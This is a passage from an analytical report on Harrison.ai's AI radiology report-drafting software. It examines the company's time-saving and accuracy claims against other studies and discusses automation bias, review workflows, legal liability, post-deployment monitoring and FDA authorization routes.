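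"On average" could mean the average of the percentages for each finding, or the percentage of all missed abnormalities that were in the drafts. Suppose radiologists missed 200 lung nodules and two collapsed lungs, and the drafts included 100 of the nodules and both collapsed lungs. Averaging the two percentages gives 75%, but the drafts included only 102 of the 202 missed abnormalities, or about 50%. If Harrison.ai averaged the percentages for its 14 findings, a few rare findings could have raised or lowered the result considerably.

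The announcement gives no false positive rate alongside the 63%. A useless program that listed all 14 findings in every draft would still include 100% of the abnormalities that radiologists missed.

### How much of a shift could a 49% cut save?

Suppose a radiologist spends 40% of a shift on scans for which the software can draft reports. If drafts cut that time by 49%, they would save 0.40 × 0.49 = 19.6% of the shift, or about 94 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Replacing 49% with the ends of the company's confidence interval gives a saving of 17% to 22% of the shift.

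A radiologist who spent the saved time reading could read about 24% more scans per shift, in the same mix (1 ÷ 0.804). The 49% figure would mean nearly twice as many scans only if the software covered every scan and the radiologist did no other work.

The calculation also holds only if the 49% cut applies to all the time a radiologist spends on an eligible scan. "Reporting time" might mean the time from opening the images to signing the report, or only the time spent producing text. If producing text takes half the time spent on each eligible scan, a 49% cut to that half saves only about 10% of the shift.

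### How many findings could drafts add or remove?

This second example is also hypothetical, except for the company's 63% figure. Radiologists read 1,000 abnormal cases with one abnormality each. Without drafts, they catch 900 of the abnormalities and miss 100.

| Step | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed unaided, but present in the draft | 63% of 100 | 63 |
| Recovered, if readers accept 70% of those | 70% of 63 | 44 |
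| Caught unaided, but missing from the draft | 15% of 900 | 135 |
| Lost, if readers drop 5% of those | 5% of 135 | 7 |
| Net gain | 44 − 7 | 37 |

Radiologists using the drafts would miss 63 abnormalities instead of 100, so their sensitivity would rise from 90% to about 94%. This 63 matches the 63 in the first row by coincidence.

The losses are easy to overlook because the company's figure concerns only the 100 cases that radiologists missed. There are nine times as many cases that they would have caught, so even a small tendency to rely on the draft can matter. In general, the net gain is:

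$$G = M\,d\,a - C\,o\,r$$

M is the number of abnormalities that readers miss unaided, d is the share of those that appear in the drafts, and a is the share of those that readers accept. C is the number that readers catch unaided, o is the share of those that the drafts omit, and r is the share of those that readers then drop. The gain disappears when r reaches 44.1 ÷ 135, or about 33%. Above that, readers would miss more abnormalities with the software than without it.

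The two reader behaviors are probably linked, because a radiologist who relies heavily on the drafts will accept more of the findings they add but also drop more of the findings they omit. A radiologist who signed every draft unchanged would gain all 63 abnormalities the drafts add and lose all 135 they omit, for a net loss of 72. Experiments that show radiologists deliberately wrong AI output can measure how heavily they rely on it.

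The formula also has no term for false positives. Suppose the 1,000 abnormal cases come with 4,000 normal ones, the drafts report a false finding in 5% of the normal cases, and radiologists accept 10% of those findings. That adds 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 20 false positives to the signed reports, some of which will lead to unnecessary scans or biopsies. If radiologists accepted 30%, there would be 60. Subtracting the false positives from the 37 abnormalities gained would not give the net benefit, because a missed cancer and an unneeded CT scan do different amounts of harm. A drafting tool might also prevent some false positives by describing as normal something that a radiologist would have wrongly called abnormal.

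To replace these invented numbers with real ones, Harrison.ai would need to publish how often its drafts omit findings that radiologists catch, how often the drafts add false findings, and what the radiologists in its reader study did in each case.

### Results for other drafting tools

#### Northwestern's X-ray drafts

The largest study of AI-drafted X-ray reports in live practice comes from Northwestern University's 12-hospital system in Illinois. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, June 2025) describes a custom-built model that drafted reports for X-rays of every part of the body. The model produced each draft in a few seconds and placed it in a template inside the radiologists' usual reporting software, which logged reporting times.

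The researchers compared 11,980 X-ray studies that radiologists reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the model. The average time fell by 29.4 seconds, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true average reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 27%, which is well below Harrison.ai's range.

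A control group of radiologists without the model did not get faster over the same period, so a general speedup is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomized, and radiologists chose when to use the template. If they tended to choose it for simple scans, the model saved less time than the results suggest.

Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. The number of reports that needed a later correction was also nearly the same, 16 without drafts and 17 with them. These results suggest that drafts don't greatly reduce accuracy, but they could have missed a small reduction. Later corrections only include errors that somebody noticed, and a few extra serious errors per thousand reports would be hard to detect in a sample of 800.

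Radiologists edited the drafts a lot. The median number of word changes was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two groups, so a draft may not need to be close to the final text to save time.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether software could use the drafts to flag unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention, without showing the alerts to staff. It flagged 24 of 33. The drafts for the other nine stated that there was no significant pneumothorax, and radiologists had described eight of those nine as small, suspected or uncertain. One flagged patient had a large pneumothorax that a preliminary reading had missed. The emergency department had discharged the patient and called them back six hours later.

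HealthDay's article on the study, *AI can boost radiologists' efficiency without sacrificing accuracy* (2025), led with the 40% efficiency gain that some radiologists achieved. The average gain was lower, and a hospital buying the software for a whole department should expect something closer to that.

Northwestern later used generative AI for CT. In *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, Carey says reporting efficiency rose by nearly a quarter across 52,230 CT exams, mostly of the brain, abdomen and pelvis. This is encouraging for software that drafts CT reports, as Harrison.ai's may do.

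#### The 2025 reader study in *Radiology*

Hong also led a reader study of AIRead, a drafting model from Soombit.ai. Five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays, and drafts saved an average of 14 seconds per image, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*. The systematic review of AI and human interpretation reports times of 34.2 seconds without drafts and 19.8 with them. This 42% reduction is just below the lower end of Harrison.ai's confidence interval.

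Unlike Harrison.ai's announcement, this study reports both faster reading and accuracy results from the same experiment. Sensitivity improved for several findings. For a widened mediastinum, which can be a sign of a torn aorta, it rose from 84.3% to 90.8%, so radiologists missed about 40% fewer of these cases. The corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the model's developer, so replication by an independent group would be useful.

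#### A 2026 trial in three Chinese hospitals

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, tested a small model called Janus-Pro-CXR on 296 patients. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one starting from the model's draft and the other working without a draft. A senior radiologist then finalized the report.

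The average time fell 18.3%, from 147.6 seconds without a draft to 120.6 seconds with one. For X-rays with three or more findings, it fell 16.4%. Experts also gave the reports that started as drafts a higher average quality score, 4.36 compared with 4.12.

No radiologist read the same X-ray twice, so memory could not affect the result. But the comparison depends on the two groups of radiologists being equally fast and skilled to begin with. The gain in quality may not apply to senior radiologists, who have less room to improve.

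#### Cognita's internal figures

Mosaic reports that its rival drafting tool, Cognita CXR, increased average interpretation efficiency by 18% and improved detection of certain findings by 16% to 65%, according to AuntMinnie. Medical Device Developments describes these as preliminary results from internal studies. Neither article gives the number of radiologists or X-rays.

An 18% gain in efficiency could mean 18% less time per scan, or 18% more scans per hour, which means 15% less time per scan. The detection figures are also ambiguous, but if sensitivity for some finding rose by 65%, it must have started at 61% or lower, because sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. Unaided radiologists therefore missed at least 39% of those abnormalities. Either the finding is very easy to miss or the company chose difficult cases, and either way the improvement would probably be smaller on an ordinary day's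 X-rays.

The two companies' accuracy figures are not comparable, because Harrison.ai's 63% covers only what was in the drafts, while Cognita's figures at least cover what radiologists detected when they used its tool.

#### The wider literature

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026. They judged none at low risk of bias and 86 at high or serious risk. For technical validation studies, they assessed how cases were chosen, the quality of the reference standard, the blinding of expert assessors, and the handling of cases for which the software produced no usable text.

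The effects on workload were mixed. In one brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but having AI draft the impression increased editing time. The reviewers could not pool the results because no two studies measured the same outcome in a compatible way. The review excluded preprints and conference abstracts, so it doesn't cover some of the newest systems. One excluded preprint, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), describes a three-reader pilot in which simulated drafts cut the average time from 573 to 435 seconds (24%), even though half of the cases had errors planted in the drafts.

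### Why drafts may save less in live practice

The percentage savings are much larger in reader studies than in hospitals.

| Drafts from | Setting | Time without drafts | Time with drafts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison.ai | Pilot reader study | Not stated | Not stated | 49% |
| AIRead | Reader study, chest X-rays | 34.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 42% |
| Janus-Pro-CXR | Three hospitals, chest X-rays | 147.6 seconds | 120.6 seconds | 18% |
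| Northwestern | Live practice, all X-rays | 189.2 seconds | 159.8 seconds | 15.5% |

Drafts saved more seconds per X-ray in hospitals than in the AIRead study, with savings of 27 seconds in the Chinese hospitals and 29 at Northwestern, compared with 14 in AIRead. The percentage savings are smaller in hospitals because each report takes much longer without a draft. A radiologist at work also looks up the patient's history, opens earlier scans and answers the phone, and a draft does little to speed up any of this. If a draft halves the 60 seconds a radiologist spends composing text, it saves 50% in an experiment that times only the composing, but 16% when the whole report takes 189 seconds.

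Harrison.ai's 49% could therefore be accurate even if radiologists save much less time in a hospital. With Northwestern's 15.5% instead, the hypothetical radiologist above would save 30 minutes, or 6% of the shift, rather than 94 minutes.

Responsibility for a real patient also makes people check more carefully. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed drafts for 24 cases outside radiology and rated them about as good as their own writing. The physicians did not report saving significant time, which the researchers attribute to their having to verify everything in a document they are responsible for. The study was tiny and relied on the physicians' impressions, but a radiologist who signs a report has the same duty.

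Time savings from AI can also vary within a hospital. Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 39,323 chest CT scans from the year before and the year after it introduced an AI tool that assesses lung nodules but doesn't draft reports. According to AuntMinnie, reporting time fell by almost 15% overall and by 25% for specialists in chest imaging, but rose by 7.1% for scans from the emergency department. A radiologist looking for a blood clot in an emergency may have little use for a list of nodules, but still has to read it.

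Some of the gap between Harrison.ai and Northwestern may come from a better model, which should need fewer corrections. Northwestern's model was running in 2023, and its text-writing part has only 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Part of the saving may also have nothing to do with reading images. Rad AI's *What Happens When Radiology Reporting Friction Disappears?* reports a 20% median cut in time per report at one large practice, using software that prepares text from earlier reports and lets the radiologist dictate what has changed. That cut is about as large as the savings from drafts in hospitals, though it comes from a vendor's own comparison of one year with the next, with no control group.

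Harrison.ai could run a randomized trial in working hospitals to settle much of the question of whether drafts make radiologists faster and more accurate. The software would show a draft for a randomly chosen half of the eligible scans, so radiologists could not choose to use drafts only on easy scans. The reporting system would log how long each report took, and independent radiologists would check the signed reports without knowing which scans had come with a draft.

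Such a trial would need far more scans to measure errors than to measure time. If reporting times varied as much as Bai and colleagues observed, about 50 reports in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 27 seconds. The researchers would need about 850 abnormal scans in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in missed abnormalities from 10% to 6.3%, as in the hypothetical example. If one scan in five is abnormal, that means about 8,500 scans in total, and accounting for differences between radiologists would raise the number further. A pilot large enough to show that drafts save time can easily be much too small to show whether they make the signed reports safer.

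## Checking and signing a report that AI has drafted

In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, the company promises that the radiologist "stays firmly in control, reviewing, editing, and approving every report." Radiologists can change anything in a draft before they sign it, but they can only correct the errors they notice. Their control therefore depends on what they look at before signing.

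Radiologists have long signed drafts that someone else wrote. In most departments, residents (doctors training in the specialty) write preliminary reports and certified radiologists review them, according to *RadCLARE*. A supervisor can ask a resident why they called an effusion unchanged, and learns over time which residents tend to miss rib fractures. A radiologist who reviews a draft from software needs other ways to find out where the draft is likely to be wrong.

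### Which errors are visible in the text?

The examples below use the invented chest X-ray of the 71-year-old, who had a growing effusion on the left, a nodule partly behind the collarbone and no central line.

| Error | Example | Visible from the text alone? | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | No mention of the nodule | No | Read the whole image |
| False finding | A central line that a nurse has removed | Only if another sentence or the patient's record contradicts it | Look for the line |
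| Wrong side | Effusion on the right | Only if the findings and impression disagree, or the record does | Look at both lungs |
| Wrong comparison | Effusion "unchanged" | Rarely | Open the earlier X-ray |
| Wrong severity | A large effusion called small | Rarely | Judge or measure the fluid |

In every row but the first, the radiologist can tell where to look from a sentence in the draft. In its instructions for planting omissions in test reports, *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) requires the altered report to "still read naturally and coherently", so proofreading cannot find such an omission.

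To check a draft's comparison with an earlier exam, a radiologist needs both scans. *RADAR* (2026), a test for software that reviews CT reports, left out every correction that referred to an earlier exam because a single CT scan cannot confirm it. A radiologist can quickly check whether the draft names the correct side of the body, but *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* warns that a missed side error can lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the chest.

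Omissions also seem to be more common than false findings in real drafts. In a large chest X-ray study covered by Huang and colleagues' systematic review, evaluators reported missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of AI reports and false findings in 11.3%. The rates for radiologists' own reports were similar, at 17.8% and 9.7%.

Even people who are looking for errors miss some. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checked reports without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted in each. They logged an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. They may have considered some of the planted errors too minor to log, since they graded 71% of the hallucinations as clinically insignificant.

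Reviewers also disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-generated reports, and 295 of the 369 corrections (80%) were each flagged by just one radiologist. Agreement was slightly lower on the original reports. The final text therefore depends a lot on who reviews the draft.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

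Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment would have been better. Researchers usually measure it by giving radiologists incorrect AI output and counting how often they accept it.

In the best-known experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

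*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, so the "AI" label may not be the cause of the errors. This suggests that a resident's mistaken draft can mislead a supervisor too, though a resident writes far fewer drafts than a program does.

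#### When the AI misses something

The most relevant recent result on omissions is from a study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool.

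That means they missed about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have caught (32 ÷ 71). In the worked example on recovered and lost findings, drafts stopped helping when the loss reached 33%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because missing marks on a mammogram differ from missing sentences in a draft, and the example used invented rates.

When the tool marked something harmless, the same readers correctly cleared 39% of healthy patients (their specificity), up from 21%. This is perhaps because they became more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, which would raise specificity but lower sensitivity. The study design cannot rule this out because all the unaided readings came first.

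Eye tracking gives some evidence that the readers looked less carefully, but the differences were tiny. When the AI missed the cancer, they fixated on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47. AuntMinnie says that their fixations were also shorter in these cases (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), but the researchers' abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports that difference for the false-positive cases.

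#### When the AI gives a wrong assessment

Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan led a study in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it afterward, they abandoned a correct first impression in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

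Forming a first impression before seeing the AI's output made surprisingly little difference. The 33.9% probably understates how often the AI overturned correct first impressions, because the two groups of 180 together include every altered reading (60 cases × 6 readers), even those in which the first impression was already wrong.

The AI was wrong far more often in this study than a product on the market should be, and half of the patients had cancer. The results show that the effect exists, but they are a poor estimate of how often it occurs in a working hospital.

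Two other experiments suggest that trainees are more vulnerable:

- In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents chose the correct management in 84.0% of breast cases when a language model's risk estimate was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. The decline in diagnostic accuracy was concentrated among residents early in their training. Part of each gap may reflect help from the correct estimates, because the comparison is with good advice rather than none.
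- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing a heatmap and the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. For students, wrong feedback cost 9.6 points.

#### Errors in drafted reports

All of these experiments used marks, categories or short estimates. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, the three-reader pilot with errors planted in half of its simulated drafts, is closer to Harrison.ai's product. It found no significant difference in the number of clinically significant errors between final reports that began as drafts and those that began as standard templates.

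This is mildly reassuring, since the radiologists also worked faster with the drafts. But with only three readers, the study could easily have missed a harmful effect. It also took place outside patient care. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a 2023 chest X-ray study, notes that its participants faced no legal or financial consequences for a mistake. In practice, radiologists may be more careful, or less careful late in a long shift.

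### How to organize the review

A hospital can set up the review in several ways, and the choices can be combined.

| Procedure | Cost in time | Errors it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Read the images, then open the draft | A second pass to compare the two | Omissions in the draft |
| Open the draft, then read the images | Little, if the radiologist still reads everything | Findings the radiologist would have missed |
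| Show only where the draft and the radiologist's own report differ | Dictating a report, then resolving the differences | Omissions by either one |
| Confirm each finding separately | A few seconds per finding | False findings, wrong side, wrong severity |
| Sign once at the end | Almost none | None by itself |

#### Images first or draft first

Pesapane's group suggests that radiologists first read the images unaided and record what they think before seeing the AI's output. The record can be a short note instead of a full report. For the 71-year-old, "pneumonia on the right, bigger effusion, nodule at the top left" would be enough for the radiologist to notice that the draft left out the nodule.

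Examining the image before opening the draft should, in principle, add little time, because a careful radiologist examines the entire image either way. If opening the draft first is much faster, some of the time saved may come from examining the image less thoroughly. A reader study could test this by comparing both missed findings and reading time between the two orders. Harrison.ai's announcement does not state which order the radiologists followed in the pilot study that found a 49% time saving.

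The radiologists in *NV-Reason-CT* read each scan before turning to the AI and, by their own assessment, had missed nothing for it to find. A draft that catches missed findings may help radiologists who read this way less than it helps those who are tired or rushed.

#### The whole draft or only the differences

If the radiologist writes a report first and the software shows only where its draft disagrees, the draft can add findings without leading the radiologist to leave others out. In the worked example, this could keep the 44 recovered findings and avoid the seven lost ones. But the radiologist still has to write the report, so most of the time saved on reporting disappears. A hospital might use this method for scans where a miss would be especially dangerous and show full drafts for the rest.

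The software would also have to distinguish real disagreements between two reports from differences in wording. If it treats "a little fluid" and "small effusion" as different findings, radiologists will spend time dismissing false alarms and may start to ignore the real ones. In Chen's study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no AI marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

#### One signature or many

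If a draft contains ten statements and the radiologist takes three seconds to check and confirm each one, that adds 30 seconds, about as much as Northwestern's drafts saved per X-ray. Asking radiologists to confirm only abnormal findings, comparisons and devices would take less time and cover the statements most likely to change treatment.

Asking radiologists to confirm each sentence of a draft works poorly for findings the AI missed, because the draft has no sentence about them. A fixed checklist of regions that radiologists often overlook, such as the area behind the heart, could help. But radiologists can click through a checklist as easily as they can sign a draft without checking it, so a hospital would need to test whether the checklist reduces errors.

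### Does familiar prose make errors easier to spot?

Some companies tailor their text to the individual radiologist. Rad AI's Impressions product writes "using the doctor's own language", according to Imaging Technology News. A supporter of drafting could argue that this makes review safer, because a radiologist who always describes the lungs first and the bones last doesn't have to adjust to an unfamiliar style and should quickly notice when a sentence doesn't match the image.

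This is plausible for a false finding or a wrong side if the radiologist is looking at the image. It does not apply to an omission, because a familiar report without the nodule looks like those the radiologist writes for patients who have none. Familiarity could even do harm if the radiologist is less careful in checking sentences that sound like their own.

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. In an experiment described in EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*, readers looked at the image more when they used structured reports than when they used free text, and structured reports filled in by AI improved diagnostic accuracy. These results favor a list of findings over prose, but the experiment did not compare familiar prose with unfamiliar prose.

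Researchers could test this directly by putting the same errors into drafts in the radiologist's own style, drafts in a generic style and structured lists, then counting how many errors of each type remained in the signed reports. They would need to report omissions separately, because radiologists might catch more wrong-side errors but fewer omitted nodules, and a combined count could hide the difference.

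### What the software can show the reviewer

#### Heatmaps

A heatmap colors the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. The system that Mall and colleagues built for Harrison.Rad 1.5 can produce one for a whole answer or a single word, so a radiologist could see which region led to "effusion" and which led to "left". The map also changes with the question, so asking about a pneumothorax highlights a different part of the same X-ray than asking about rib fractures.

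Mall and colleagues tested the maps on two public datasets in which experts had marked the relevant region. They counted a hit when the highlighted region fell within the marked one.

| Test | Heatmap on the right region | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 90.2% | 61.2% |
| Bone X-rays with fractures | 78.7% | 90.2% |

On the chest X-rays, the model gave a wrong answer in 38.8% of cases, but the heatmap missed the right region in only 9.8%. Even if the answer was wrong every time the heatmap missed, at least 29.0% of all cases had a wrong answer and a well-placed heatmap. That is at least 74% of the wrong answers (29.0 ÷ 38.8). On the fracture images, at least 11.5% of cases had the opposite problem, a correct answer with a heatmap outside the marked area.

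Mall and colleagues take the chest result as evidence that the model uses the image, and they may be right. But a map that highlights the correct area doesn't prove that the sentence about it is true. The map can still save the radiologist time by showing where to look. It doesn't help with a finding the model leaves out, unless the software also queries the model about that finding and displays the result.

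Heatmaps did seem to help in Pesapane's study. With them, readers followed 17.8% of the altered advice, down from 36.1%, and abandoned a correct first impression in 17.2% of readings, down from 33.9%. However, readers saw the heatmaps only in the last of three rounds, after reading the same mammograms twice. The researchers had also changed the AI's recommendation rather than the model itself, so the heatmap probably still reflected the original assessment. Any mismatch could have warned readers in a way that a genuine model error would not.

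#### Confidence scores

Harrison.ai already displays confidence scores in at least one detection product. Hall (2025), in *Harrison.ai Launches AI-Powered Chest CT Software*, describes them alongside overlays that show where each finding is. A score for generated text is harder to produce, because the model does not simply choose from a fixed list of findings. Mall and colleagues combine three internal signals:

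$$\text{confidence}=1-(w_e H+w_d D+w_c V)$$

H measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the input, D how much its attention components differ, and V how unstable its internal representation is from layer to layer. The weights w set how much each signal counts. The software also corrects for "attention sinks", parts of the input that attract attention regardless of their content and make the model look more certain than it is. This correction lowered the score for one chest X-ray with a lung mass from 0.81 to 0.79.

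The score is not calibrated, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that about 80% of such statements are true. Mall and colleagues describe theirs as only a relative indicator, and their examples show why. The model answered correctly about an 1890s X-ray of a hand, with a confidence of just 0.76. It identified an apple in an artificial chest X-ray as a breast implant, and repeated that answer with high confidence when challenged. The company says its own system rejects inputs that it recognizes as too unusual.

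The software also reads all three signals at the last word of an answer. If it were used that way on a ten-sentence draft, it would produce one score for the whole report, and the radiologist could not tell from that score which sentence to doubt.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* says physicians are more likely to use a system's output when it comes with clear confidence information. This is useful if the information is accurate, but if the confidence ratings are uncalibrated, a "high" rating next to a false sentence could make the radiologist less likely to delete it.

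### Who answers for a missed finding

The radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, even if AI drafted it. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold AI developers liable. Harrison.ai gives assurances that the radiologist is in control, which is consistent with leaving most of the legal risk with the radiologist. A patient might still sue the hospital or the manufacturer, depending on the country and the facts of the case.

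US researchers have tested how jurors might react. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, according to Medicine@Brown (2025). AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, gives the detailed results:

| What the jurors learned | Held the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Held the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
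|---|---|---|
| AI caught the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

A draft that mentions a finding, such as a brain bleed, can therefore weaken the radiologist's legal position, because a saved copy could become evidence if the radiologist deletes the sentence. But the radiologist is only partly protected if the draft omits the finding, since half or more of the jurors still blamed the radiologist when the AI had missed it too.

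When jurors learned that half of the AI's positive results were false, the share who held the radiologist liable in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Radiologists therefore have both a legal and a clinical reason to ask Harrison.ai for the false positive rate, which its announcement did not include.

Mock jurors in a 2026 *Nature Health* study considered a case in which AI correctly flagged a CT scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. They were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than against one who had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

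Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice must weigh the delay against the legal benefit. According to a separate AJMC news report (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality. A radiologist who signs a draft with an omission is in this situation.

These studies measure reactions to short written cases about software that flags scans. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, deliberate together and might see the edit history of a drafted report. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) that in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors. They also cite US evidence that jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting an AI's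 recommendation. If radiologists come to believe this, they may leave doubtful findings in their reports to protect themselves, and patients will have more unnecessary follow-up scans.

### Monitoring after deployment

A study before launch cannot show how radiologists will treat drafts after they have read thousands of them. A presentation on the FDA website that uses draft reporting as a case study states that "pre-market testing is not enough" and that risk should determine how often to monitor a product and what to check.

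In *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues describe human oversight as a spectrum from "human-in-the-loop" to "human-out-of-the-loop". A hospital could move toward the latter without changing any settings if its radiologists gradually checked less.

#### Edit rates

The reporting system can record how often radiologists change a draft, which sentences they change and how long they keep the images open. These data are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If radiologists sign a growing share of drafts unedited, as in the KARA-CXR study, the drafts may be getting better or the radiologists may be checking them less carefully. A rise after a software update suggests better drafts, while a slow rise with the same version is more worrying.

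If one radiologist edits 10% of drafts and a colleague edits 50% of similar ones, someone should find out why. The colleague may be correcting real errors or just rewording.

#### Audits of unedited drafts

Radiologists may sign a draft without edits because it is accurate or because they checked it poorly. To find out which, a hospital can have other radiologists read the images for a random sample of unedited reports without seeing the reports. This takes a lot of work, and even if auditors check 1,000 reports and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), or 300 in every 100,000 unedited reports. Auditors can learn more from the same effort by adding cases in which a later CT scan, operation or return to the emergency department suggests a missed finding.

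A hospital could also plant errors in a few drafts and record how many its radiologists catch. The system would have to restore the correct text before any report reached a patient's record, and the radiologists should know that these tests take place.

#### Drift

Drift is a change in performance over time, which can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner, begins treating more children or installs a new version of the software. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, includes case studies on an audit of pneumothorax detection and the effects of software and scanner updates. The guidance excludes productivity tools that do not analyze images, so it seems to cover software that drafts reports from scans but not software that only tidies dictation.

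Short trials are unlikely to reveal slow changes. Northwestern's study of drafts in live practice ran from November 2023 to April 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. A hospital that uses the software for years would need to repeat its audits, ideally with a fixed set of test cases rerun after every update.

Harrison.ai's announcement lists "methods for ensuring AI safety at scale" among the company's recent launches but does not describe them. For drafting software, such methods should at least include a way to find errors in reports that nobody edited.

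#### What "no serious incidents" covers

Harrison.ai also says it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries "with no serious incidents or field safety corrective actions reported". Field safety corrective actions are steps, such as recalls, that a manufacturer takes to deal with a risk from devices already in use.

If a product had an obvious, repeated fault that injured patients, somebody would probably have reported it by now. But zero reported incidents in 16 million is not an error rate. If hospitals noticed and reported every serious incident, that count would imply a true rate below about one in five million. By contrast, the radiologists in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* found about three critical errors per 100 original reports. Most errors in radiology never become reported incidents, either because they cause no serious harm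 or because nobody connects the harm to the report.

AI makes it harder to connect harm to its cause. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (2026), from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, explains that patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but that clinical AI is largely invisible to them. If a radiologist signs a draft that omits a nodule and a doctor finds cancer two years later, the hospital may record it as the radiologist's miss and never check what the software wrote.

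The 16 million studies are also mostly the wrong kind of evidence for drafting, since the company's current generation of AI models, according to Mall and colleagues, looks for a predefined set of findings. Some may have involved drafts, because Annalise Reporting was on sale outside the United States, and Aengus Tran told Rajan, in *Harrison.Ai CEO Says Radiologists Need Evidence, Not AI Hype*, that the company had customized a drafting product for Manipal Hospitals. The announcement does not give the number of drafts or the number that radiologists signed without changes.

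## Getting from designation to authorized and paid use

Harrison.ai could realistically seek authorization through a 510(k) submission if a sufficiently similar device is already legally on the market, or through a De Novo request if not. Premarket approval is less likely because the FDA already treats other software that reads scans as moderate-risk.

### Has the FDA authorized a drafting tool?

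The FDA had not authorized any drafting tool by June 2026, as Palmer reported, but it is less clear whether the agency authorized one between July and early December. Harrison.ai's designation is weak evidence that it did not, because the FDA would have had to compare the company's software with any designated device it had already authorized for the same use. Buyers can check a drafting tool by looking up its number in the FDA's databases and reading the indication for use.

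A first authorization would probably be a De Novo, which is rare for AI devices. Only two of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorized in the second quarter of 2026 were De Novos, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). Over three decades, 1,376 of 1,430 AI devices (96%) came through the 510(k) route, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

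### Choosing between 510(k) and De Novo

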